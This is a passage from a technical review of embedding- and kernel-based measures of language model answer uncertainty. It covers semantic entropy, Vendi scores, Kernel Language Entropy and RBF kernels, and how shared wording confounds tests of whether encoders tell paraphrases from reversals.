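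The treatment of noise also changes the entropy. In the earlier example of seven answers for Paris, two for London and one for Lyon, the correct entropy is 0.80. Suppose that the minimum is three and that answers match exactly when they name the same city. The London and Lyon answers are then all noise. Discarding them gives an entropy of 0, and treating them as one group gives 0.61. Giving each its own group gives 0.94, because the two London answers no longer count as agreeing.

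K-medoids divides the answers into a fixed number of groups. It picks that many of the answers as centers, called medoids, to make the total distance from each answer to its nearest medoid as small as possible. With one group, the chain stays whole, and with two, the algorithm cuts it on one side of B. But we don't know the right number of groups in advance.

Raveendran and colleagues try every number of groups from two to ten, or up to the number of answers if that is smaller. They reject a grouping if the average distance from a group's members to its medoid exceeds a limit, τ. They compare the remaining groupings with the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when groups are compact and far apart. The procedure stops adding groups when another one brings little improvement. If there is no such point, it takes the grouping with the lowest index.

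Because the search starts at two groups, the method puts all answers in one group only if their vectors are practically identical, with distances below 10⁻⁸. If a model gives ten answers that all mean "Paris" but a few use different words, the search splits them into at least two groups. If the answers are equally probable, the entropy is then at least 0.33 instead of zero.

The limit on average distance can also allow different answers into the same group. A group of seven copies of "Paris" and one "London" has seven distances of zero, so its average is an eighth of the distance between the two cities. Even with τ at 0.10, the strictest value in the search, the group passes if "Paris" and "London" have a cosine of 0.68 or more. The index may still score better with the two answers separated.

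Raveendran and colleagues choose τ separately for each model and dataset, based on how well the resulting entropy predicts wrong answers. The average choice was 0.11 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.23 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. At these values, two answers with a cosine of 0.93 could form a group if LLaMA wrote them but not if Falcon did. Choosing τ this way is reasonable for tuning an error detector but hard to defend as a test of meaning, because whether two answers mean the same thing does not depend on which model wrote them.

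The method's mistakes are easy to inspect. Each medoid is an answer the model gave, so a person can read the medoids and see whether two groups have the same meaning.

### Entropy without groups

Kernel methods avoid the threshold by computing an entropy directly from the table of similarities. They need a kernel that gives every answer a similarity of 1 with itself, such as cosine or the RBF kernel. For n answers, dividing the table by n makes its diagonal entries sum to one. Mathematicians call this sum the trace, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so the scaled eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ behave like probabilities. Their entropy,

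−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ,

is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, take its exponential as a measure of diversity. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 when all n answers are identical and n when every pair has a similarity of zero.

For two answers with similarity k, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. At k = 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56 and a Vendi score of 1.75, so the two answers count as about 1.75 distinct answers.

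If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the Vendi score agrees with ordinary grouping. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that the nonzero eigenvalues then equal the groups' shares. With seven answers for Paris, two for London and one for Lyon, the eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80, as before, and the Vendi score is 2.23.

Real embeddings do not give similarities of exactly 0 or 1, so the von Neumann entropy also counts variety in wording. Friedman and Dieng's result, restated in terms of entropy, is that when answers in different groups have zero similarity, the total is the entropy of the group sizes plus the average entropy inside the groups, weighted by size. If the seven Paris answers use different wordings and have a Vendi score of 1.5 among themselves, this adds 0.7 × ln 1.5, or 0.28. The total then rises from 0.80 to 1.09, even though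 the model's uncertainty about the city has not changed.

Pasarkar and Dieng define a family of Vendi scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For the three cities, the score of order 0 is 3, the number of groups. The usual score, of order 1, is 2.23, and the score of order 2 is 1.85. The score of infinite order, which depends only on the largest share, is 1.43. Low orders are more sensitive to rare answers, but with real embeddings they also pick up small differences in wording. At order 0, the score counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small, so ten wordings of one answer would usually score 10.

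The entropy score also depends on the number of samples. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected von Neumann entropy never falls as the sample grows. A score from five answers is therefore not directly comparable with a score from twenty, even if the same model produced both sets.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use the von Neumann entropy of an RBF kernel on sentence embeddings to separate ambiguity in a question from a model's lack of knowledge. One of their example questions is who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could mean a team or a player. The method has a language model write out the possible readings, then samples answers to each. The entropy of the answers to each reading, averaged over the readings, represents lack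 of knowledge. The entropy of all the answers together minus this average represents ambiguity.

This separation also depends on accurate similarities. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the model consistently gives one answer to the first and a different answer to the second. If the two answers have a similarity of zero, the measured ambiguity is ln 2, or about 0.69. If their similarity is 0.96, it is only 0.10, even if the answers are incompatible. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses the same method and cautions that the result measures how answers vary under the chosen clarifications, not the question's true ambiguity.

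### Average similarity

A simpler score needs no eigenvalues. In *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2024), Gruber and Buettner define kernel entropy as minus the average similarity between two outputs drawn at random. They estimate it from n answers as

−(1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. Identical answers score −1, and answers with zero similarity score 0. In their main experiments with language models they use an RBF kernel on embeddings from e5-small-v2, a small sentence encoder.

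With cosine as the kernel, this score depends only on the average of the embeddings, not on how they are arranged around it. If the average vector of n answers has length L, the mean cosine between different answers is (nL² − 1)/(n − 1).

Two sets of ten answers can have the same kernel entropy but different Vendi scores. Suppose the first set consists of two groups of five identical answers, and the two groups' embeddings are at right angles. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.44. In the second set, every pair has a cosine of 0.44. The kernel entropy is −0.44 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 6 for the second, because the second set's embeddings point in ten different directions.

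The RBF kernel does separate these two sets, because its exponential gives a few very close pairs more weight than many moderately close ones. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.52 for the set with two groups and 0.33 for the spread-out set, so the kernel entropies are −0.52 and −0.33.

Friedman and Dieng also object that average similarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large sample split into equal groups that have nothing in common, going from two groups to four lowers the average similarity from 0.5 to 0.25, but going from twenty to forty lowers it only from 0.05 to 0.025. The Vendi score doubles in both cases.

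Average similarity also ignores how features combine. Suppose four answers each give a city and a year, and sharing one of the two counts as a similarity of 0.5. Two answers of "Paris, 1998" and two of "London, 1999" have an average similarity of 0.33 across the six pairs. Four answers that cover every combination of those cities and years have the same average. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, which reflects the second set's greater variety.

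### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin and colleagues apply the von Neumann entropy to language models in a method called Kernel Language Entropy. They start with a graph with one node per answer. An entailment model classifies each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the weight of the edge between the two answers if the result is entailment, 0.5 if it is neutral and 0 if it is contradiction. Two answers that entail each other therefore have an edge of weight 2, and two that contradict each other have no edge.

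They then turn the graph into a kernel. If W is the table of weights and D is a diagonal table with each node's total weight, the graph Laplacian is L = D − W. From it they build one of two kernels:

- The heat kernel is exp(−tL). It describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the edges in time t.
- The Matérn kernel is (2ν/κ² · I + L)^(−ν), where I is the identity matrix. It has one setting, κ, for how far similarity spreads and another, ν, for its smoothness.

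Both kernels are valid for any symmetric table of nonnegative weights, even one that is not itself a kernel. Finally, Nikitin and colleagues rescale the kernel so that every diagonal entry is 1/n, then compute its entropy.

For two answers joined by an edge of weight w, the rescaled heat kernel gives a similarity of tanh(wt). The table below uses the default t = 0.3 and takes the exponential of the entropy to get an effective number. In the sets of ten answers, every pair has the same relation.

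| Relation | Edge weight | Two answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 1.72 | 1.17 |
| One entails the other, the reverse is neutral | 1.5 | 1.82 | 1.66 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 1.92 | 3.66 |
| Contradiction both ways | 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

The order is right in both columns if the entailment model is right, but the numbers are harder to interpret. Two equivalent answers count as 1.72 because heat has only one edge to spread along. Ten answers have many more paths between them, so ten equivalent answers come close to 1. Because neutral pairs get half weight, ten answers with ten unrelated details count as fewer than four.

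The setting t controls how quickly differences disappear. Nikitin and colleagues suggest choosing t without labeled data by starting with a graph that has no edges, adding edges one by one and plotting the entropy. If the entropy falls to nearly zero after only a few edges, t is too large.

They also prove that Kernel Language Entropy can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping. The proof constructs a suitable kernel:

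1. Arrange the answers by group, and give every pair of answers in different groups a similarity of zero. The table then consists of separate blocks along the diagonal.
2. If group c has probability p(c) and m answers, fill its block with the number p(c)/m.
3. An m × m block of ones has one eigenvalue equal to m, and the rest are zero. The block for group c therefore has one nonzero eigenvalue, p(c).
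4. The eigenvalues of the whole table are those of its blocks, so its von Neumann entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is semantic entropy.

For the three cities, every entry in the 7 × 7 Paris block is 0.1, and the block's nonzero eigenvalue is 0.7. The theorem shows that kernels can express everything that groups can, and more. But the proof builds its kernel from groups that are already known, so it does not show that a kernel computed from text will find the right groups.

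The theorem and the method are sometimes only indirectly relevant to embeddings. Nikitin and colleagues test only kernels derived from entailment judgments, and they list kernels on embeddings among the options that still need investigation. Their results therefore do not show that cosine similarity or an RBF kernel on sentence embeddings would work as well.

*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) makes that substitution, using RBF similarities between embeddings as the edge weights and keeping the heat kernel with t = 0.3. But an RBF similarity cannot exceed 1, whereas the original weights go up to 2. Ten word-for-word identical answers therefore have a weight of 1 on every edge, which gives an effective number of 3.66, the same as for ten neutral answers in the table. The score can still rank questions by uncertainty, but it cannot be read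 as the number of different answers.

### What changing the kernel can do

Researchers who find cosine too coarse often replace it with an RBF kernel. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the RBF kernel is

exp(−γ(2 − 2cos)) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos)).

This RBF similarity increases with the cosine, so pairs of answers are in the same order under both measures, whatever the value of γ. The kernel changes only how far apart the similarities are.

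The AUROC for separating equivalent pairs of answers from non-equivalent ones depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for cosine and for every RBF kernel. Any RBF threshold also produces the same groups as some cosine threshold. With γ = 1, for instance, an RBF threshold of 0.82 corresponds to a cosine threshold of 0.90.

If cosine similarity ranks two pairs of answers in the wrong order, the RBF kernel keeps that order. Suppose, for illustration, that "It is in Paris" and "It is not in Paris" have a cosine of 0.96, while "It is in Paris" and a paraphrase have a cosine of 0.90. The table gives the effective number of answers in each case.

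| Answers | Cosine | RBF, γ = 1 | RBF, γ = 10 | RBF, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and its reversal (cosine 0.96) | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| An answer and its paraphrase (cosine 0.90) | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Ten wordings of one answer (all cosines 0.90) | 1.65 | 2.23 | 9.38 | 10.00 |

The correct numbers are 2 for the reversal and 1 for the other two rows. Raising γ brings the reversal closer to 2 but moves the paraphrases further from 1. At γ = 100, the two pairs are practically indistinguishable.

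Larger samples can make the mistake easier to see. Repeating each answer in the first row five times doesn't change the row's effective number. A model that contradicts itself half the time would therefore score 1.10 with the cosine kernel, while a model that gives one answer in ten wordings would score 1.65. With γ = 10, the scores would be 1.80 and 9.38.

A very large γ turns the score into a count of distinct embeddings. At γ = 100, even a pair with a cosine of 0.98 has a similarity of only exp(−4), or about 0.02. Answers then count as agreeing only if their wording is identical or nearly identical. Such a score may help predict errors if confident models tend to repeat themselves, but it does not measure shared meaning.

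Published values of γ vary widely. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* fixes γ at 1 and reports that Walha and colleagues used 100 for one of their datasets. Sankalpana and colleagues write the kernel with a bandwidth σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²). They tried σ from 0.1 to 0.7 (γ from 50 down to about 1) and settled on 0.1, but acknowledge that they have no principled rule for choosing σ.

The choice of γ can still change which questions look most uncertain, because the order of pairs by similarity does not determine the order of larger sets. For example, one set of three answers might have two identical answers and a third whose embedding is at right angles to theirs, while in another set every pair has a cosine of 0.8. With the cosine kernel, the first set has an effective number of 1.89 and the second 1.62. With γ = 1, the order reverses and the numbers are 1.87 and 1.97. With γ = 10, they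 are 1.89 and 3.00.

The correct order depends on what a cosine of 0.8 means for the encoder and the question. The cosine kernel orders the two sets correctly if the second set contains three paraphrases, but the larger values of γ do so if it contains three responses that differ only in the city they name. Tuning γ can therefore raise the AUROC for detecting wrong answers without improving the recognition of equivalent pairs.

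To change the order of pairs, a kernel has to use something other than the cosine between the two embeddings:

- Entailment judgments add information from a model that reads both answers together. In the heat kernel of Nikitin and colleagues, a contradiction has no edge, however similar the wording. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) also uses a heat kernel, on a graph that connects alternative tokens when they do not contradict each other.
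- New weights for the coordinates change the cosines themselves. Cao's reweighting, described in the previous section, is an example.
- The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ × the sum of absolute coordinate differences), can order pairs differently. A difference of 0.3 in each of four coordinates is a distance of 0.6 but a sum of 1.2, while a difference of 0.7 in one coordinate is 0.7 by either measure.
- Sequence kernels compare the texts directly. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) uses one for settings where no suitable encoder exists.

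A kernel that ranks pairs differently from cosine similarity does not necessarily rank them better. The Laplacian kernel depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so rotating all the embeddings together would change its values but not the cosine similarities. There is no obvious reason why the original axes should reflect meaning. Sequence kernels compare wording, so they may share the weaknesses of word-overlap measures.

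A heat kernel on an embedding graph is a partial exception, though all its weights still come from cosines. With only two answers, its similarity increases with the RBF weight, so the order of pairs stays the same. With more answers, heat can also travel through a third answer and bring two distant ones closer. This can correct some mistakes when several paraphrases link two answers that mean the same thing. It can also worsen the chain problem, since "Paris or London" would connect "Paris" to "London".

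### Should similar answers count as partly the same?

Cosine and entailment kernels allow partial agreement, which hard grouping rules out. Nikitin and colleagues argue this is an advantage. They imagine two language models that each give answers with three different meanings, in the same proportions. The first model's answers are unrelated, while the second model's include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace". Semantic entropy is the same for both models, but Nikitin and colleagues argue that the second should count as less uncertain because its answers are closer in meaning.

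Walha and colleagues make a similar argument using descriptions of temperature. Hard grouping treats "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" as three separate meanings. A model that alternates between the first two seems more certain than one that alternates between "extremely high" and "moderate", but hard grouping cannot capture this difference.

Using partial agreement between answers can also reduce the effect of clustering mistakes. Nikitin and colleagues describe a question that Llama 2 70B Chat answered correctly but for which semantic entropy was high. The entailment model had identified only two of the answers as equivalent, so most of the others became separate groups. The heat kernel gave a lower uncertainty because it also used weaker connections between the answers. Nikitin and colleagues expect this to help most with long, detailed answers, which rarely entail each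 other exactly.

But similar answers can still be incompatible. Kolmogorov and Laplace were both mathematicians, but a model that names each half the time when asked which of them proved a theorem is as uncertain as it can be between two answers. The same is true of a model that splits evenly between "1998" and "1999" as the year of a launch. If the two years have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the cosine kernel counts that split as 1.10 answers.

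A graded similarity score of 0.9 might also mean either that two answers probably say the same thing, with some uncertainty from the encoder, or that they certainly say different things about closely related subjects. Partial credit is a reasonable way to handle measurement error in the first case, but it hides a real disagreement in the second.

Whether partial credit makes sense depends on how much a near miss matters. If a forecast of "somewhat high" is almost as useful as "extremely high", a graded score is more informative than three separate groups. For a question with one correct name or date, a close answer is still wrong. Graded similarity may still help predict errors on such questions, if models give more scattered answers on subjects they have learned little about, but it doesn't count how many different answers a model gave.

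Even where partial credit is appropriate, the similarity scores have to reflect the differences that matter. A person reading a thermometer would consider 20 degrees closer to 21 than to 30, but an encoder trained on pairs of texts may not give 20 and 21 the higher similarity score.

Nikitin and colleagues also test a weighted average of the heat kernel and a kernel that represents semantic entropy. The two are weighted equally by default, so answers in separate groups can still have some similarity. Both kernels depend on an entailment model, so combining them loses the main computational saving of embeddings.

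## Tests on pairs that control for shared wording

Grouping answers by cosine only works if answers with the same meaning tend to have higher cosines than answers with different meanings. One way to test this is to take some sentences, write a paraphrase and a reversal of each, and see which has the higher cosine with the original. But people write paraphrases and reversals differently, and that can determine the result regardless of how the encoder handles meaning.

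### The overlap confound

Writers usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or swapping a word or two, but they replace nearly every word to restate it in fresh language. In short software and medical instructions, Frias found that reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original sentence, while full restatements had about 0.06. In a test set written this way, high word overlap goes with different meaning, so the test can't separate the effects of meaning and wording.

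Suppose, for illustration, that a shared meaning raises an encoder's cosine by 0.10 and close wording raises it by 0.30:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Within each column, the pair with the same meaning has the higher cosine, so the encoder's AUROC is 1 when wording is held constant. But the naive test set contains only reversals in close wording, with a cosine of 0.85, and paraphrases in distant wording, with a cosine of 0.65, so the same encoder's AUROC on that set is 0.

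An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal has a higher cosine than every paraphrase, whereas guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Inverting the ranking would sort the whole set correctly, which suggests that cosine is tracking some other property that happens to correlate with the labels. The inverted ranking would be useless in practice, because it would rate unrelated sentences as the best paraphrases.

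Shared wording can also make a method look better than it is. According to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), question pairs with high word overlap are usually paraphrases in Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of over 400,000 pairs. A program that measured only word overlap would do well on this dataset.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the *PAWS* dataset to expose this shortcut. The two sentences in each of its 108,463 pairs share most of their words, but only some of the pairs are paraphrases. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words for different trips. They made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged whether the meanings matched.

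Leading models trained on the older datasets got less than 40% of these pairs right. Adding PAWS examples to their training data raised their accuracy to 85%. In *Forgettable Examples*, BERT scored 91.3% on the Quora pairs but 32.2% on 677 PAWS question pairs. Accuracies below 50% on a yes-or-no task suggest that the models labeled most high-overlap pairs as paraphrases.

These results come from classifiers trained to judge pairs, so they do not directly measure how well cosine similarity works. PAWS also lacks pairs that share few words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) partly fills this gap by collecting paraphrases with as little shared wording as possible. To separate meaning from wording, a test needs equivalent and non-equivalent pairs at both high and low levels of shared wording.

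### A corpus with all four combinations

Frias built a small corpus of this kind in August 2026. Each original sentence, or anchor, has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision in wording that is either close to the anchor's or distant from it. The following invented example uses "The Louvre is in Paris" as the anchor.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | The Louvre is located in Paris | France's capital has that museum |
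| Opposite decision | The Louvre is not in Paris | France's capital lacks that museum |

Both variants in the left column have a Jaccard index of 0.83 with the anchor, and both in the right column have 0, so any difference in cosine within a column must come from something other than the number of shared words.

The corpus covers two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses are distinct and whether a constraint survives rewriting. Each task has 10 anchors with four variants each, for 80 pairs in total. Frias matched overlap separately for each anchor without running any encoder, so the cosines could not influence the choice of pairs. The matching was necessary because in an earlier handwritten corpus, pairs that should have had equal overlap averaged 0.72 in one class and 0.52 in the other.

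Frias then tested nine configurations of seven encoders, some with different prefixes or vector lengths. The table gives the range of AUROCs across both tasks.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close against distant wording, with the decision held constant | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same against opposite decision, with wording held constant | 0.440–0.815 |
| Naive design: distant agreements against close reversals | 0.000–0.040 |

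For each of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the naive design compared 10 agreements with 10 reversals, making 100 comparisons. In 13 combinations the score was exactly 0, meaning that an agreement never had the higher cosine. The highest score was 0.040, meaning that an agreement had the higher cosine in four comparisons. These results are unlikely to be due to luck, because if the two labels were interchangeable for each of the 10 anchors, a perfect separation in either direction would occur in 2 of 1,024 cases, or about 0.2% of the time.

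When wording was constant, the same encoders did much better, with a median AUROC for the decision of 0.74 on one task and 0.73 on the other. The inversion in the naive design therefore came from the choice of pairs combined with the encoders' strong response to wording.

The near-perfect result for wording depends partly on the large gap in Jaccard index between Frias's close and distant variants, about 0.64 to 0.68. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. The effect of wording on cosine therefore depends on how much the wording differs, and a small difference in wording need not outweigh a difference in meaning.

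For grouping answers, the most relevant comparison is between a complete reversal and a paraphrase with the same high word overlap, about 0.72. The encoders BGE and mxbai reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.895 on the hypotheses, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraints. Both encoders therefore respond to reversals when word overlap is matched.

Other configurations did no better than guessing. The configuration Frias took from a deployed system had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.440 for the decision. It used shortened vectors, but restoring their full length gave AUROCs of 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening was not the only cause of the poor results.

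The exact figures are uncertain because each cell has only 10 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for BGE's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Picking the two best of nine configurations after seeing the results also favors those that scored well by chance, although the same two configurations led on both tasks. One language model generated the texts under one person's direction, and one annotator labeled them. The corpus is good evidence that some encoders can separate reversals from paraphrases, but it is too small and too uniform to rank encoders or to predict their accuracy on other kinds of text.

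Frias also reports being misled by the confound while studying it. In an early comparison, reversing a sentence moved its vector less than restating it did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. This looked like a major finding until a review showed that the restatements also changed far more words. As described earlier, when the wording was matched, reversing the sentence moved the vector more than restating it did in most comparisons.

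Some older evidence against embeddings also compares pairs with different amounts of shared wording. Frias cites a 2019 biomedical evaluation by Blagec and colleagues, in which negated and antonym pairs had average cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, above those of highly similar pairs. Similarly, Cao found that a negated sentence is about as close to the original as a moderately similar one. The high cosines of negated sentences are a problem for a fixed threshold, but they do not show that encoders ignore negation.

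### The same effect in a larger test

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 encoders on more than 13,000 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an edited version that changes its meaning. They produced the edits in four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of its meaning, showing for example who bites whom.
2. A rule changes one part of the graph, for example by adding a negation or swapping two participants.
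3. A generator turns the new graph back into a sentence.
4. An entailment model compares the result with the original, and the edit stays in the dataset only if the model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

Two people checked 200 of these pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them.

The paraphrases from PAWS shared most of their words with the originals, with an average word similarity of 0.9, while those written by ChatGPT averaged only 0.4. The edited sentences stayed close to the original wording in both sets. The PAWS set is therefore closer to a matched comparison, and the ChatGPT set is closer to the naive one.

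The table gives scores for five of the encoders. Each score combines AUROC with the share of cases in which the paraphrase has a higher cosine similarity than the edited sentence. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Encoder | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| LaBSE | 0.97 | 0.54 |
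| SGPT-125M | 0.75 | 0.40 |

All 29 encoders scored lower on the ChatGPT set. The two sets contain different sentences, so wording may not explain the whole drop, but its direction agrees with Frias's result on a far larger sample. Scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 0.34 to 0.80, so the choice of encoder matters a lot.

General benchmark rankings are only a moderate guide to choosing an encoder for comparing meaning. Li and colleagues' ranking of 29 encoders had a correlation of 0.54 with the encoders' ranking on MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding tasks. Of the 29, the encoder that ranked highest on MTEB finished in the lower half of Li and colleagues' ranking.

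### Why the best threshold moves

An encoder that orders pairs correctly when the amount of shared wording is held constant can still misclassify some pairs when one threshold is used for all of them. In the illustration above, a threshold of 0.90 separates the two pairs with close wording but rejects the distant paraphrase. Lowering it to 0.60 separates the two pairs with distant wording but accepts the close reversal, so either threshold gets three of the four cells right.

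In Frias's corpus, the best cut-offs for similarly and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using one cut-off for both lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs) by 5 to 15 percentage points. Frias also tried measuring the overlap in wording and adjusting the cut-off accordingly, but this failed on newly written text.

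A high threshold therefore overstates a model's uncertainty by splitting paraphrases, and a low one understates it by merging reversals.

How often this happens depends on how the sampled answers are worded. For short factual answers, overlap may even help. If a model always writes "The service launched in" and then a year, answers with the same year are identical and have a cosine of 1, while answers with different years have a lower cosine. If the model varies its wording, answers that agree may share few words, as in the naive design. Neither Frias nor Li and colleagues tested answers that a model had sampled for one question, so their results don't show how common each kind is in practice.

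### Which changes of meaning get high cosines

The type of edit also affects how easily an encoder separates the edited sentence from a paraphrase. Li and colleagues counted how often the edited sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

| Edit | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its antonym | 31.0% |
| Adding a negation | 29.2% |
| Swapping roles | 20.8% |
| Removing a detail | 10.3% |
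| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.7% |

The low rates in the last two rows are partly a result of the filter, because Li and colleagues kept only edits that the entailment model classified as contradictions. If "snake" becomes "animal", the new sentence often follows from the original, so the filter tends to exclude such edits. The figures are therefore weak evidence about answers that differ only in detail, such as "Paris" and "On the Rue de Rivoli, in Paris".

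One of their originals is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it". Negating it by changing "need" to "don't need" gives a sentence with a Jaccard index of 0.91 with the original, while the paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", has an index of only 0.27. To rate the paraphrase as closer in meaning, an encoder has to give the single added word more weight than all the differences in the paraphrase.

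Negation looks easier in *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), which compares an English sentence and an edited version of it with a translation of the original. The translation shares few words with either English sentence apart from names and numbers, so the edited version gains little from reusing the original's wording. Negation was the easiest of four edits on average across 14 encoders and more than 275 languages, ahead of swapped roles, antonyms and more general words.

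This difference between the tests suggests that shared wording causes much of the trouble with negation within one language. The comparison is not conclusive, because Michail and colleagues also used different encoders and a looser filter. Their edited sentences, unlike the originals, also pass through a generator, so an encoder could sometimes match the original to its translation because the edited sentence is awkward, regardless of the change in meaning.

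**Antonyms.** Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" reverses the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", but the deployed configuration in Frias's audit gave the two versions a cosine of 0.9608. Antonyms have the highest error rate in the table, possibly because they tend to appear in similar sentences and because swapping them adds no negation word for the encoder to detect.

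**Quantities and units.** "Take 5 mg a day" and "Take 5 g a day" differ by one short token, but the second dose is a thousand times larger. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) argues for testing numbers inside whole sentences, because practical applications rarely handle numbers in isolation. This reasoning also applies to grouping answers, where a date or dose may be the only part that matters.

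"Staff must log every request" and "Staff should log every request" have nearly the same wording, but only the second allows exceptions. Degrees of certainty raise a similar problem. Truong and colleagues compare "Global warming is real" with versions that express different levels of confidence. Two answers from a model differ in meaning if one presents a claim as true and the other presents it as only possible.

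Frias also measured how well the deployed configuration separated several types of edit from faithful rewrites, using two sets of texts:

| Edit | AUROC, original set | AUROC, separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Frias concludes that negation is not the worst problem, but this ranking may partly reflect the overlap confound. Changing "must" to "should" alters one word, while the faithful rewrites in the original set shared few words with their sources (average Jaccard index 0.33). An AUROC near 0 would then mean that the harmful edits changed less of the wording than the harmless ones, without showing that the encoder responds less to obligation than to negation. The two sets are also small, containing 26 and 30 edits of all types, with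 5 and 10 faithful rewrites.

"The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" use the same words but swap the roles of the two animals. Encoders have an error rate of 21% on such pairs, so they usually do better than an average of fixed word vectors, which could not tell the two sentences apart.

Some pairs swap one named entity for another, as in "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in London." Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that two large encoders separated such swaps from paraphrases almost perfectly. This is encouraging for factual questions, where many wrong answers differ from the right one in a name. But the test compares each sentence only with its own paraphrase and edited version, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee that one threshold works for all questions.

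**Paraphrases that share few words.** Encoders can also make the opposite error and give low similarity scores to texts that mean the same thing, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and "The snake bites the tiger". *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) measures how rewording affects scores on 19 English datasets. After language models rewrote the texts, the average score of three encoders fell from 70.45 to between 64.61 and 68.14, depending on the kind of rewriting and the model that did it. Earlier, *PTEB* (2025) found lower scores on 18 of 20 datasets after paraphrasing.

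Some of these losses may come from rewrites that changed the meaning. Human raters gave PTEB's paraphrases an average similarity of 4.05, well above the required 3, but only 70% of the Hausa pairs and 84% of the French pairs met that requirement. PTEB's benchmark scores measure performance on tasks such as classification and search, so they don't directly give the share of paraphrase pairs that would fall below a cosine threshold.

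### Dilution in long responses

Small edits become harder to detect as a text gets longer, because they affect a smaller part of the vector. In the simplified model used earlier, where each word has a fixed vector at right angles to all others, adding one new word to a text of n different words gives a cosine of

√(n / (n + 1)).

Adding "not" to a four-word text gives a cosine of 0.89 with the original, rising to 0.98 for 20 words and 0.995 for 100 words. A paraphrase that replaces a fifth of the words has a cosine of 0.80 at any length, so the text with the reversed meaning scores higher than the paraphrase, and the gap grows with length.

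Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give an example from a sentence of 44 words about Fulbright grants. It begins by stating that additional funding "may be available". They changed this in two ways and computed cosines with the original, using the encoder SONAR:

| New wording | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| "may very well be available" | 0.96 |
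| "may not be available" | 0.98 |

The negated sentence is closer to the original than the rewording that barely changes the meaning is. Word counts alone could produce this order, since "very well" adds two words and "not" adds one. The simplified model gives about 0.98 for two added words and 0.99 for one. So the example illustrates dilution well but doesn't show that SONAR ignores negation.

Michail and colleagues tested the effect of length by editing one sentence in texts of different lengths and leaving the rest unchanged. In one dataset, average accuracy was 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. In another, it fell by 16.0% from sentences to paragraphs. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so a drop of that size removes a considerable part of the encoders' advantage over chance.

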